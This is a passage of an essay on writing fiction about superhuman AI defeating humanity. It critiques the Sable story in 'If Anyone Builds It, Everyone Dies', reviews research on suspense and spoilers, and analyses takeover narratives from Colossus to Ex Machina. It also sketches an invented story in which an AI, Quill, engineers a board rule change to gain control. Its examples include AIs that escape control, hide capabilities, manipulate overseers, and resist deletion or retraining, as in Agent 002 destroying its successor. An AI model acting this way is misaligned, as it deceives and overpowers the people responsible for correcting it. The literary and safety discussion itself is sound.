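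He preferred *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that he helped to write. Its AI slowly develops the wrong goals during testing, and people gradually give it control of the economy because that makes money. The Sable story, by contrast, struck him as one wild twist after another, each giving readers a new chance to decide it sounded crazy. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares were still answering critics from around 2005, who insisted nobody would be stupid enough to connect a powerful AI to the internet. That was why, he thought, Sable has to "earn" its power by hacking and spreading disease, when real companies would simply hand it over.

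Alexander is probably right about what readers find believable, which is awkward for authors who say they chose plausibility over realism. But his alternative, in which people give the AI everything it wants, would weaken the story in another way, because the AI wouldn't have to be very clever and the reader would learn only that people were greedy or careless. The scene of Sable's night at Galvanic works only if the company resists. It might be more believable for the company to resist at first and hand over control later, which is roughly what happens once the disease arrives.

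Other reviewers found further assumptions. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), pointed out that the story relies heavily on a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman ability, which the book describes in only two sentences of its introduction and never defends. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on such a leap. Collier disagreed, arguing that people who can study a series of gradually stronger AIs should have more than one chance to make them safe. Transformer's *Book Review* praised the book for explaining why nobody can predict how a superintelligence would kill us, but found "too many insufficiently-justified assumptions".

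*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* asks why Sable wants to survive at all, given how strange the book expects an AI's desires to be. The reviewer, who has a background in social science and national security, also doubts that all of Sable's copies would cooperate, since identical twins share their DNA and still quarrel. The review then asks what happened to the period when an AI could win but might also lose. An AI afraid of being retrained might have to attack during that period, and even the much stronger side in a war is sometimes unlucky.

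That last question would make a good plot. If an AI knows that the next round of training may change what it wants, it has a deadline, and its best plan may not be ready by then. Sable faces this problem on its night at Galvanic but solves it on the first attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer some of these points in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*. Their best guess is that one AI will pull ahead, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI released it, even if its rivals are only slightly worse. To show how a small difference can grow, they compare two nuclear chain reactions, in which each neutron produces either 0.98 or 1.02 new ones. After a hundred generations, a thousand neutrons have become about 130 in the first and more than 7,000 in the second. They also admit that a story with one AI is easier to write. Several competing AIs would need factions and internal politics,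 which they thought would distract readers without changing the ending.

They suggest three other ways the story could have begun. Researchers might discover how to make an AI learn throughout its life, or progress might stall for a decade until somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third version, there is no breakthrough. AIs slowly take over more of the economy, people patch each problem as it appears, and everything is mostly fine until one ordinary day when the AIs have become strong enough to push humanity aside if they act together. This is close to the gradual story Alexander wanted, so his disagreement with them is more about which story to tell than about which stories are possible.

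It's a pity that these openings are only on the website. The book gives Sable many ways to steal money and files, which few readers in 2025 would have thought impossible, but offers only one account of how it became so capable. An author using this technique should put the most options at the point every route passes through. A single page sketching two other companies, where dangerous AIs emerge by different methods in the same year, would have answered Alexander better than another way to steal money.

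### Stories that nobody can disprove

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of an AI company called Mechanize, complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book as a whole relies on parables and analogies instead of evidence, and that a third of it is a story about Sable. Their main objection is to the theory behind the story, which they regard as unfalsifiable in practice if it predicts only what future superintelligent AIs will do and nothing testable about earlier AIs. They compare distrusting friendly chatbots on the basis of this theory to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but they argue that nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

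Yudkowsky and Soares use the Sable story to support a claim about the real world, so it matters whether the story can be falsified. No story can be falsified in the way a theory can, and nobody holds this against *R.U.R.*, but offering several routes to one ending makes the Sable story unusually hard to argue with. If a critic shows that Sable couldn't have hacked Galvanic, it could still have used the spies. Even if the critic rules out every listed option, Sable could use a channel that nobody can foresee, and no evidence could rule that out.

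Building a superintelligence would test the claim in the book's title, which would be false if people survived. But if the claim is true, nobody would be alive to learn the result. The story relies on a comparison with chess, but anyone who doubts that a chess engine is stronger than they are can play against it, while all the evidence of Sable's strength comes from the authors, who invented it.

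Some readers disagreed with the essay about what kind of evidence was needed. One argued that a dangerous behaviour might not appear until AIs become very capable, so its absence today proves little, and that a chain of reasoning can still justify concern. Another reader, who hadn't read the book but had heard both authors on podcasts, wanted them to spend more time on observations.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell doubters that the arguments in Part I "are what ultimately carry the case", and that the story in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* is an attempt to bring those arguments to life. They also invite anyone unpersuaded to write an equally detailed story of how everything goes. In their experience, the optimistic versions make the AI either unrealistically powerless or unrealistically easy to align, meaning easy to give the goals its makers intended.

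The first reply works well against quibbles, because doubting the bagpipes doesn't show a fault in Part I. It works less well against Alexander, Collier and the semi-outsider, who object to claims they think Part I fails to establish. It doesn't answer Barnett and colleagues, who had already read Part I and found that it lacked evidence.

The invitation is a better idea, because it makes the doubter do an author's work and decide what Galvanic's engineers notice, what they do about it, and why Sable hadn't prepared for that. Many people will find this harder than they expected. But a happy story of ten steps is just as improbable as a grim one, so a doubter who takes the invitation literally is bound to write a story that Yudkowsky and Soares can find fault with.

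The doubter can avoid this by using the same technique. Perhaps an engineer reads the logs, or Sable's copies disagree about what they want, or an early attempt at escape fails and frightens governments into acting. The narrator only has to report that one of these happened and follow it to a world where people survive. This version has as many options as the original and is just as hard to refute. The reader will choose between the two by judging how capable Sable is and how well people would respond, which neither list of options can settle.

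### A Sable more like today's models

AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute video that also explains the book's arguments. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes and the reason for each. The makers wanted a simpler plot and an AI closer to current systems, to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to put people in danger. They say they don't think the book's choices are unrealistic.

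The video drops parallel scaling, the invention that Alexander disliked most. The book's narrator compares Sable less to 200,000 people talking to each other than to "200,000 brains sharing memories", whereas the video shows Sable as many separate copies. Viewers who have used a chatbot can easily imagine a crowd of them. But a crowd of ordinary minds wins partly by numbers, so humanity looks more outgunned and less outclassed. The copies also have to coordinate, which gives the humans a chance to intercept them.

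The video's Sable also thinks in words, which makes it less alien and lets viewers follow its plans. This is harder for a scriptwriter, because every thought shown on screen has to be worthy of a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky and Soares could leave most of Sable's thoughts unwritten, since no human could have read them. If the thoughts are readable, the scriptwriter also has to explain why nobody at the company reads them. If nobody bothered, the humans lose through negligence.

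Galvanic's failed alarms are a better answer, but the video drops or simplifies them too. In the book, the company tested its precautions on earlier models, and they worked. The precautions fail with Sable only because it has started to think in a new way. A simpler explanation probably wouldn't make the engineers look so competent and the AI so far ahead of them.

In the book, Sable goes through more than a trillion of its lists of numbers during its sixteen hours of thinking. If each were worth one English word, a person reading for sixteen hours a day would need about 14,000 years to get through them. The video's AI thinks less than this. The change has little effect on the plot, but it removes one of the few measures of Sable's advantage that a reader can grasp at once, the same one Vinge used with his captive in the locked house.

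The change that weakens the story most is to the escape. The video's Sable retrains itself directly, while the book's Sable gets Galvanic to do it, by choosing its thoughts so that the next morning's routine training will spread them. Direct retraining is easier to explain and closer to what an AI with access to its own files might do, but any intruder with the right password could do it too. The book's version is the best move in the story. It needs no weapon or stolen money, and the engineers install their opponent's plan themselves, following their usual procedure and pleased with how it went.

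Other cuts make Sable seem less careful. In the book, Sable holds back its best mathematical result to avoid attention. It also builds narrow specialists that follow orders, because it can't yet trust a smarter successor. These details show that Sable sees dangers its makers missed, including the danger of building something more intelligent than itself. Leaving them out saves time and makes Sable look bolder, but it also makes it easier to imagine catching Sable.

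The makers tried to regain some credibility outside the story. Their companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists sources under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?", including research on AIs that resist being shut down or notice that someone is testing them. It also links to critics of the book, among them Barnett and colleagues. Like Gwern's hidden links, these sources let viewers check individual parts of the story after they have seen all of it. Viewers can confirm that real AIs have done some of the things Sable does, but not that one AI could do them all in the right order without being caught.

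## Building a plot when the ending is known and the means are not

The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives away the ending of the book's Sable story, but this needn't ruin the story. Most episodes of the television series *Columbo* begin by showing the murderer commit the crime, and viewers keep watching to find out how the detective will prove it. Similarly, readers who know that an AI will win can focus on how it wins.

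In *The Fear of Knowing* (2025), a collection of essays on spoilers that he edited, Simon Spiegel notes that the ending of many films is a given, and the unexpected happens on the way there. He takes up a distinction between outcome spoilers, which reveal how a story ends, and process spoilers, which reveal how it gets there. He also argues that most forms of suspense work even when the audience knows the outcome. An author who announces humanity's defeat on page one gives away the outcome but can still reveal the process, which may be the larger part of the story.

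### Measuring suspense and surprise

Three economists, Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015), in *Suspense and Surprise*, worked out a way to compare the two parts. They assume that at each point in a story the reader gives every possible answer to some question a probability, and that these add up to 1. Surprise is the size of the change that has just happened in those probabilities, and suspense is the size of the change the reader can expect next:

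surprise = sum of (probability now − probability before)²

suspense = expected sum of (probability next − probability now)²

A student about to open a letter from a university feels suspense, because her belief about getting in is about to change a lot. If the university later tells her it sent the acceptance by mistake, she feels surprise.

Reasonable readers can't expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction, or they would have moved them already. Ely and colleagues show that this gives the author a fixed "budget of variance". From the opening until the full answer is revealed, the expected squared changes in belief add up to the same total however the author arranges the clues. That total is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the possible answers, where *p* is the probability the reader gives each answer at the opening.

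Suppose readers are 95% sure that the AI will win. The budget for that question is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

You can check this by imagining that the author reveals the winner all at once. Nineteen times out of twenty, both probabilities move by 0.05, and the squares add up to 0.005. One time in twenty, both move by 0.95, and the squares add up to 1.805, so the average sum is 0.095.

Now suppose readers are considering four routes by which the AI might win and think them equally likely. The budget for that question is

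4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75

This is almost eight times as much, and more than the 0.5 an author gets from an ending that could go either way.

The author can use up the 0.75 by ruling out routes one at a time. Going from four routes to three uses 0.083, three to two uses 0.167, and choosing between the last two uses 0.5. So ruling out the first route alone changes the reader's beliefs by nearly as much as settling who wins.

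Ely and colleagues assume that readers prefer steady suspense to one very suspenseful chapter surrounded by dull ones, so the best plan for suspense reduces the reader's uncertainty by the same amount in each chapter. An author who has narrowed the possibilities to two routes should therefore take several scenes to choose between them. Twists should also become rarer and bigger as the book goes on. For a question with two equally likely answers and ten chapters, their formulas give a 15% chance of a reversal in chapter two, which would take the reader from 66% confident in one answer to 28%. In chapter ten the chance is under 3%, but the reversal would take the reader from 97% to zero.

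*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested this definition of suspense with a task based on blackjack and found that it helped explain what people felt. A novel may have many more possible outcomes than blackjack, though. *Modelling Suspense in Short Stories as Uncertainty Reduction over Neural Representation* (2020) adapts the formulas to fiction by measuring how much each sentence changes the situation in the story, rather than how much it changes the reader's beliefs about the ending.

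A more serious difficulty for AI stories is that readers don't care equally about every question. Most people would rather know whether humanity survives than whether the AI used bribery or forgery. The model allows for this by giving each answer a weight. If readers care ten times as much about who wins, the budget for the ending rises from 0.095 to 0.95 and exceeds the 0.75 for the routes. The author can make the route matter to a character. If bribery would ruin the narrator's brother and forgery would send her to prison, readers will care which one the AI chooses even when they are sure it will win.

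### A route the reader never imagined

Readers can't feel suspense about a possibility that hasn't occurred to them. *What killed the cat?* (2024), which defines curiosity, suspense and surprise in formal logic, gives the example of a woman who can see a closed box. She feels suspense because she knows that the box is either empty or not and that she will find out when she opens it. If she had never noticed the box, its contents might still surprise her, but she would have felt no suspense beforehand.

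Ely and colleagues avoid the problem by inventing a mystery writer, Mrs. X, whose murderer is always someone the reader met at the start. The readers in their model update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which can never raise a probability from zero. A completely unforeseen route, which can astonish the reader only once, is therefore outside the model.

Real readers usually leave some room for "something I haven't thought of", and the chess analogy can make them leave too much. Readers who fully accept that they can't foresee a superhuman AI's moves might put 90% on "something else" and split the remaining 10% among the four routes they know about, which lowers the budget from 0.75 to about 0.19. As the AI seems more brilliant, readers care less about which of the listed routes remain.

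One remedy is to show the parts of the AI's winning plan early, without explaining what they are for. If the AI buys a sardine cannery, for example, readers can wonder why for two hundred pages. The other is to choose a contest with few possible moves, such as an election with seven voters, so that readers can believe they have thought of nearly every move.

In the Sable story, the narrator often lists several routes and reports in the same paragraph that one of them works, which leaves no time for suspense. Moving the list three chapters earlier would give the reader something to worry about before the outcome is revealed.

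### Experiments on knowing the ending

In the economists' model, nothing is worse for a story than a spoiler, because it removes all the reader's uncertainty at once. Real readers seem to mind much less. For *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories*, Leavitt and Christenfeld (2011) gave 819 students in California short stories by writers including Agatha Christie, Roald Dahl and Anton Chekhov. Four stories had an ironic twist, four were mysteries and four were more literary. Each student read three stories of one kind: one as published, one after a separate paragraph that gave away the ending, and one with such a paragraph built in as its opening. The students rated each story out of 10.

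| Kind of story | Unspoiled | Spoiled beforehand | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironic twist | 5.79 | 6.20 | 0.18 |
| Mystery | 6.60 | 7.29 | 0.34 |
| Literary | 5.03 | 5.50 | 0.22 |

Students preferred the spoiled stories every time, even the mysteries, but the differences were small. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, a reader of the spoiled version would like the story more than a reader of the unspoiled version about 56% of the time.

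The most useful result for an author, which isn't in the table, is that spoilers made no difference to the ratings when they were part of the story. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest that readers who learn the outcome in the opening paragraph expect the author to have kept something else back. Ely and colleagues cite the same result as a reason for doubt, since students given a separate spoiler may have guessed what the experimenters wanted to hear. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the result still counts against the model, because built-in spoilers should have lowered the ratings if enjoyment depended mainly on suspense.

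Other researchers then found the opposite. Benjamin Johnson and Judith Rosenbaum had 412 students read two very short stories each, one with a preview that revealed the ending and one with a preview that didn't. The students enjoyed the unspoiled stories more, by 0.23 standard deviations, and found them slightly more suspenseful and more moving. Johnson and Rosenbaum later found only "small, qualified effects" for film and television, according to the University of Maine's *Spoilers aren’t all rotten, they can enhance thrills for some moviegoers*. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2017) reports that William Levine and two colleagues also tried to repeat the California result, with 215 students, and found that some spoilers reduced enjoyment.

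In a later study, *The Role of Different Spoiler Types in the Experience of Short Stories*, Levine and Raines (2025) gave 326 students three stories with surprise endings. One was unspoiled, one came with an interpretation of its theme, and one came with the main plot points and the ending. In general, neither kind of spoiler had a significant effect.

In *Spoilers as Self-Protection*, Brookes, Rosenbaum and Ellithorpe (2024) showed 189 students a television episode about a boy whose father has been replaced by an alien. They stopped it when the alien had the boy trapped in a garage, and let the students choose a review with or without spoilers. Students who worried more about the characters also worried more about their own feelings, and so were more likely to choose the spoilers. Reading the spoilers changed neither their enjoyment nor their suspense at the end. However, the students who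 chose the spoilers may have been the ones whom spoilers bother least.

Rosenbaum's chapter in *The Fear of Knowing*, the newest review of this research, covers more than a decade of experiments. In Spiegel's summary, experimenters have become more sophisticated, but different methods still produce different and sometimes contradictory results. *The effects of spoiler types on audience immersion* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings similarly.

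Spoilers had small effects in both directions, which suggests that an author can reveal the winner without much risk. Most of these experiments used students and stories of a few pages, so they are weak evidence on whether a known ending becomes tiresome over four hundred pages. But many of the spoilers gave away the solution as well as the outcome. An author who reveals only that the AI wins gives away less than Leavitt and Christenfeld did when they told people who the murderer was.

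### Fair play and Sanderson's rule

Readers who already know the winner will judge the story largely by how well the author handles the events leading to the victory. Detective writers have argued for a century about how to handle such events. In 1929 Ronald Knox, an English priest who wrote detective novels, published ten rules for playing fair with the reader. The criminal has to appear early in the story, and the detective has to show the reader each clue on finding it. Knox also banned undiscovered poisons, because readers can't suspect a poison they don't know exists. That ban would rule out much of what a superhuman AI might invent, but an author can respect its purpose by showing readers what an invention does long before the AI uses it to win.

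The fantasy writer Brandon Sanderson proposed a similar rule for magic. The better readers understand the magic, the more an author can use it to solve problems in a satisfying way. Tolkien never fully explains what the wizard Gandalf can do, and he doesn't let Gandalf end the war with a spell. Under Sanderson's rule, readers can understand less about magic that causes problems, so a villain can be as mysterious as the author likes.

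In a story about humanity's defeat, the AI is the human characters' problem, so under Sanderson's rule its powers can stay unexplained. But if the author wants readers to admire the AI's winning move as a solution to the AI's own problem, readers need to understand the powers it used. The rule also makes the ending of *A Fire Upon the Deep* harder to defend, because people defeat the Blight with a device they don't understand.

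Knox asks for more than Sanderson does. Suppose an AI wins by imitating a banker's voice on the telephone. Sanderson would want readers to have learned earlier that it can imitate voices, which makes the trick believable. Knox would also want something slightly wrong with the call, so that readers could have suspected the trick. For example, the supposed banker might forget that he had lunch that day with the person he is calling.

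Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, try to measure fair play. They imagine a gullible reader who follows the most obvious clues and a brilliant reader who draws every correct conclusion from them. In a fair mystery, the gullible reader becomes less likely to suspect the true culprit while the brilliant reader becomes more likely to. They prove that the clues can't both inform a reader well and mislead that reader badly. The two effects together can't exceed the gap between that reader's interpretation of the clues and the brilliant reader's.

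Real readers enjoy both effects because, once they learn the answer, they go back over the clues and see them almost as the brilliant reader did. Wagner and colleagues call this improvement the "hindsight gap". Their main example is Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), in which the narrator, Dr. Sheppard, turns out to be the murderer. Sheppard reports that someone moved a chair in the dead man's study. The detail seems trivial until the reader learns that the chair hid the dictaphone Sheppard used to fake his alibi.

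To test the idea, they had language models play the gullible reader for ten of Christie's Hercule Poirot stories and nine Sherlock Holmes stories. On average, the gullible reader was wrong about the culprit for 64% of a Poirot story and 34% of a Holmes story. Human readers did better than the gullible reader by 33 percentage points on Poirot and 7 on Holmes. Only eleven of the nineteen stories had human readers, but the result fits Christie's reputation and somewhat supports Yudkowsky's complaint that Holmes doesn't leave the reader much to work out.

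Wagner and colleagues warn about "faux fair play", in which readers believe in hindsight that they could have solved a mystery when the clues never really supported the answer. Novelists can fool themselves in the same way, since they know the answer from the start. Wagner and colleagues also prove that fair play becomes harder as a story gets longer, because either the clues have to give away very little or the misdirection has to be stronger. A novelist could avoid keeping one secret for four hundred pages by giving the AI several smaller schemes and revealing them along the way.

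Readers can also become too suspicious. After pointing to the butler for most of a novel, Mrs. X will be tempted to reveal that the maid did it. If she always does this, her readers will stop believing her early clues, and nothing before the last page will change their minds about the culprit. The gullible reader did better than the humans on the Holmes story "The Man with the Twisted Lip", and Wagner and colleagues suggest that this was because people expected a twist and dismissed the obvious suspect. Anyone who has read a few stories about superhuman AIs will assume that the first scheme the investigators uncover is a decoy, so an author should sometimes make it the real one.

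### Letting the loser tell the story

Christie's narrator misleads the reader by hiding what he knows, but a narrator who is losing to an AI can mislead the reader just as well while being completely honest. Knox thought the detective's companion should hide no thoughts and be slightly less intelligent than the average reader. But in this kind of story, the narrator should be at least as bright as the reader, and preferably an expert in whatever the AI is about to exploit. That gives her a reason to notice all the clues and readers grounds to trust her when she misinterprets them.

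This choice has drawbacks. The reader can't see anything the AI does while the narrator is elsewhere, and if she is slow to understand events, readers will feel superior to her, as they do to the defeated commander in "Superiority". She also has to live long enough to tell the story or leave a record. If she survives, readers will wonder why the AI let her, and the author needs an answer.

### Hiding clues in plain sight

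A clue is easiest to overlook if it serves another purpose when it first appears. Readers don't look for a second purpose in a snowstorm that makes everyone late for a meeting. But they may have forgotten the snowstorm by the time it matters. Mentioning it again makes it easier to remember but also more suspicious, so the second mention needs an innocent reason too, such as a character still complaining about the journey.

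### Countermoves that help the AI

The oldest example of a backfiring countermove is probably Oedipus. His parents abandon him to escape a prophecy that he will kill his father, so he grows up not knowing who his father is, and kills him. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggest that knowing the ending may increase the tension, because the audience understands what awaits him. Countermoves can also backfire in war. At Cannae in 216 BC, the Romans pushed back the centre of Hannibal's line, as they had meant to, and the further they advanced, the more completely his army surrounded them.

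When the humans' own plans help the AI, the humans can be active and sensible and still lose, and readers who thought a plan was good share in the mistake. Gwern used this device when Clippy turned a laboratory's emergency system against the laboratory. But if every human plan helps the AI, readers will stop hoping that any of them will work and start to notice the author arranging the failures. At least one countermove should succeed and deprive the AI of something it wanted.

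### When the characters understand

If the characters understand the AI's plan early, they can fight it, and the story becomes one of dread. The author has to explain why knowing the plan doesn't save them. If they never understand it, like Gwern's researcher, only the reader sees the irony, and nobody in the story can react to what has happened.

Most authors will want the human characters to understand late, and the obvious place is the climax, but slightly later may work better. Spiegel's introduction describes an essay in which Matthias Brütsch argues that the twist in M. Night Shyamalan's film *The Sixth Sense* is so effective because it comes after the climax instead of coinciding with it. In a story about an AI, the humans could lose first and find out how afterwards, when they can do nothing except think about it.

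### An outline in six scenes

In this invented story, an AI called Quill prepares the papers for the board of a ferry company. It has no vote, no money and no weapons. Three of the seven directors support it and four oppose it. In April the board will vote on whether Quill should choose the candidates for four seats that become vacant in the summer, which would give it a majority. Ruth, the company secretary, tells the story.

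1. Ruth begins, "These are the last minutes I wrote without help." In January, snow keeps four directors at home. The other three are just enough for a valid vote, and they approve an engine repair. The reader is nearly certain that Quill will win but has no idea how.

2. The four opponents have dinner with Ruth and list what Quill could try. It could find an investor to buy the company, blackmail someone, win over one of them, or get the company's rules changed. They agree to test it every evening with problems of their own until they catch it making a mistake. The reader now has four routes to consider, and thinks the likeliest is that Quill will win somebody over.

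3. A stranger tries to buy shares. Ruth discovers that a family trust owns most of them and can't sell, so that route is closed. Quill finds an error in one opponent's tax return and saves him £3,000. Dunn, a supporter, grumbles that it refused to help with his daughter's wedding speech. The reader is still sure that Quill will win, and expects the man with the tax refund to change sides.

4. He doesn't, but Ruth is worried. She proposes that no director who has used Quill for private purposes may take part in any vote about it, and adapts the wording from an example in the board papers. She allows no exceptions, because an exception would be a loophole. All seven directors agree. The reader thinks that Ruth may have saved the company and, if Quill is still going to win, can't see how.

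5. An auditor reads out the names of everyone who has used Quill privately. They are the four opponents. They protest that they were only testing it, but they can't vote to change the rule, because that would be a vote about Quill. Ruth remembers the snow. The three supporters are enough for a valid vote, and Quill wins by three votes to none. The reader now knows that it won through a change in the rules, and that Ruth made the change.

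6. That night Ruth goes through the records. Quill has refused all eleven private requests from its supporters since the week the tests began. The example she adapted had appeared in the board papers three months running, and the first version contained an exception for people testing the software. The reader already knew the ending and the route, and now learns that Quill had planned both.

The table gives rough guesses at the reader's beliefs. The last column is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the routes, a measure of how much suspense about them the author can still use.

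| After scene | Quill wins | Shares | Blackmail | Winning over an opponent | Changing the rules | Something else | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – | – | – | – | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 95% | 25% | 20% | 35% | 10% | 10% | 0.755 |
| 3 | 95% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 5% | 10% | 0.565 |
| 4 | 80% | 0% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 60% | 0.585 |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

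Ruth's rule makes the reader less certain about the route. Uncertainty only falls in a plan designed purely for suspense, but Ely and colleagues found that it can rise in one designed for surprise. The rule also gives the reader some hope, which raises the budget for the ending from 0.095 to 0.32 just before the vote.

An author could replace these guesses with numbers from test readers. Ely and colleagues suggest paying people to read a mystery and guess the murderer after each chapter, and a few friends could read this story and guess what will happen after each scene. If most of them expect a change in the rules by the end of scene 3, Dunn's wedding speech is too obvious. If they still can't explain after scene 6 why Quill refused to write the speech, his objection needs to be clearer.

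## Checking that intelligence does the winning

Quill, the AI in the ferry company story, has no weapons, so it must have won by thinking. In most plots, the AI is intelligent and also has some weapons. The author will struggle to tell which of these explains its victory, because they knew from the start how clever the AI was supposed to be. Four questions can help the author check a finished draft.

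We can check whether intelligence decides the outcome by imagining that the humans also have whatever the AI uses in the decisive scene, such as missiles, robots or a virus. If they would then win, they were outgunned. When the AI gets its weapons through its own choices, as Sable does, we should instead go back to the moment before it got them and consider whether people with the same starting resources would have done as well.

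A reader can check whether the humans respond competently and still lose by replacing the worst decision any of them makes with the best one available to someone who knew only what that character knew. If the AI then loses, its win in the original story depended on that character's stupidity.

If the reader can't see afterwards why a move by the AI worked, it may have worked only because the narrator said so. An author can test this by asking a reader why the AI made that move instead of the obvious one. The test applies only to moves shown on the page, so an author who keeps the AI offstage has fewer to justify.

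One check is whether the AI wins more than one kind of contest. A chess program beats nearly everyone at chess and can't do anything else, and an AI that only ever breaks into computers may just be very good at hacking. If it also wins a negotiation and a lawsuit, readers have some reason to think it is more intelligent in general.

If the AI wins because it has better weapons or because the humans are incompetent, the story isn't about humanity being outclassed. It is a smaller flaw if readers can't follow the AI's moves, or if the story shows it winning only a few kinds of contest, because these problems only make the AI's intelligence harder to believe in.

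### Three machines with weapons

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer sealed inside a mountain. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines demand to be linked. When the governments cut the link, each machine fires a missile. One destroys a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town, and the leaders give way.

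Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, fights back sensibly. He convinces it that he needs unwatched nights with a lover, who is really a colleague carrying messages. His team tries to overload the machine, and the military starts secretly disabling the missiles during routine servicing. Colossus detects both plans. But its power comes from the missiles, which people gave it before the plot began, and its intelligence only protects that power. Without the missiles, the president could have ignored it. The humans are also only partly competent, since they built Colossus without a way to switch it off.

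*The Terminator* (1984) fails more completely. Skynet, a defence computer, starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt the survivors, who have much worse weapons and win anyway. As a last resort, Skynet sends a robot back to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John, the survivors' leader. The soldier John sends to protect her becomes John's father, so Skynet causes the birth it was trying to prevent. If either side is outclassed, it is Skynet. The robot looks for Sarah by working through the Sarah Connors in the telephone book. It is clever once, when it imitates her mother's voice on the telephone and learns where she is hiding.

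*Agent 002*, by the Polish economist Jakub Growiec (2025), is harder to judge. An AI assistant narrates its own takeover, which begins when it learns that its makers are training a successor and may delete it. It destroys the successor, copies itself around the world, sabotages rival laboratories and spreads disinformation. This goes well until people begin to organise offline, where the AI can't easily listen, and they bomb data centres and cut undersea cables. The AI's robots are early models that keep breaking down, and it fears that "my intelligence may lose to their physical force". So it releases a virus from laboratories in 30 places. About 13% of humanity survives, and the attacks stop.

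By its own account, this AI was losing until it used a weapon that its opponents could not counter. Its opponents were competent, so they were outgunned rather than outclassed. It is less clear whether readers can follow the AI's moves, because Growiec replaces most of the attacks with "[...]" and then has the narrator report the result. But it is easy to see why a virus that spreads for weeks before killing people would be hard to stop. The AI also wins at hacking and at setting people against each other, but loses the fighting on the ground.

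### Three machines without weapons

Humans lose so gently in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) that hardly anyone notices. In 2052, giant computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Then small errors appear. World Steel makes 20,000 tons too much, and a canal in Mexico falls two months behind. Stephen Byerley, who leads the world government, visits each region and concludes that members of an anti-Machine society are disobeying the Machines' instructions. He wants to outlaw the society.

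Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, tells Byerley that this is unnecessary. The Machines already know who disobeys and allow for it in their next instructions. They made the errors deliberately, each just large enough to reduce an opponent's influence. Humanity has lost control of its future to advisers that have no weapons and want to protect humans. Byerley investigated sensibly, and readers can go back and check whom each error hurt. The only doubtful verdict is on range, because the Machines do everything by running the economy, though this also wins them a political contest.

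In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), a programmer, Caleb, spends a week at the remote home of his employer, Nathan, testing a robot called Ava. Ava lives behind glass, but she can cause power cuts that turn off the cameras, and she uses them to tell Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb falls for her and agrees to help her escape by reprogramming the locks to open, instead of close, during a power cut. Nathan, who has overheard them through a battery-powered camera, says that the real test was whether Ava could manipulate Caleb, and that the plan has failed. But Caleb had suspected that Nathan was listening and had changed the locks the day before.

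In *Ex Machina*, Ava starts with only conversation and the ability to cause power cuts, while Nathan has the building, the locks and the cameras. The audience hears nearly everything she says to Caleb and can judge why it works on a lonely young man. The humans are less impressive, since Caleb could reach the locks only because Nathan had drunk himself unconscious, and Nathan had chosen Caleb as someone Ava could use. The audience also never learns what Ava whispers to Kyoko, another of Nathan's robots, before Kyoko stabs him.

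*An Exclusive Sneak Peek Into 'Carbon Zero'*, by the computer scientist Craig Stanfill (2026), is the opening of a novel in which an AI talks its way out of a company. Abigail, who has a summer job there, wants to impress her boss, Vanessa, by having her AI program, Xerxes, control the lights in her apartment, but the company's firewall is in the way. Xerxes finds a solution but keeps it secret, saying that secrecy will "create drama and uncertainty". During the demonstration, it asks Vanessa to let it put a copy of itself on the company's cloud servers. It then has Abigail open a file that lets the copy into her home network.

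Vanessa asks Xerxes for its reasoning before she agrees. Xerxes explains that only a senior manager could approve a hole in the firewall, and it thought she would refuse, but the company already keeps its products on the cloud for demonstrations. Every step makes sense. Abigail even offers to stop. Neither woman is foolish, but both want the demonstration to succeed, and neither asks how they would get the copy back.

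According to Townhall's review of the whole novel, Xerxes takes over other AI agents and predicts what people will do, but stays under its creator's control. This makes the later verdict on weapons harder to reach, because people may be losing to another person with a better AI. The reviewer found much of the scenario believable but was not convinced by how Stanfill's soldiers and courts behave. If the army or the courts fail only because the plot needs them to, the humans haven't responded competently.

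| Story | Humans would lose with equal weapons | Humans respond competently and lose | Shown moves make sense afterwards | AI wins in several kinds of contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: economics, with political results |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | No | Partly: good plots, but no off switch | Mostly | No |
| *The Terminator* | No | No: they respond competently and win | Yes | No |
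| *Ex Machina* | Yes | Partly: Nathan drinks | Mostly: one unheard whisper | Partly: mainly persuasion |
| "Agent 002" | No | Yes | Partly: many attacks skipped | Partly: loses on the ground |
| *Carbon Zero*, opening | Yes | Partly: nobody plans for removal | Yes | Partly: persuasion and networks |

An author who wants readers to fear a superior mind would learn more from Asimov's Machines, which never hurt anybody, than from Skynet in *The Terminator*, though making Skynet cleverer would not improve the film.

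### When the humans are fools

Authors who need the humans to lose often make them foolish without noticing, because they stop improving the humans' plan as soon as the AI can beat it. One remedy is to write the humans' plan first. Another is to ask a friend to play the humans, knowing only what they know, and then find an AI move that beats the friend.

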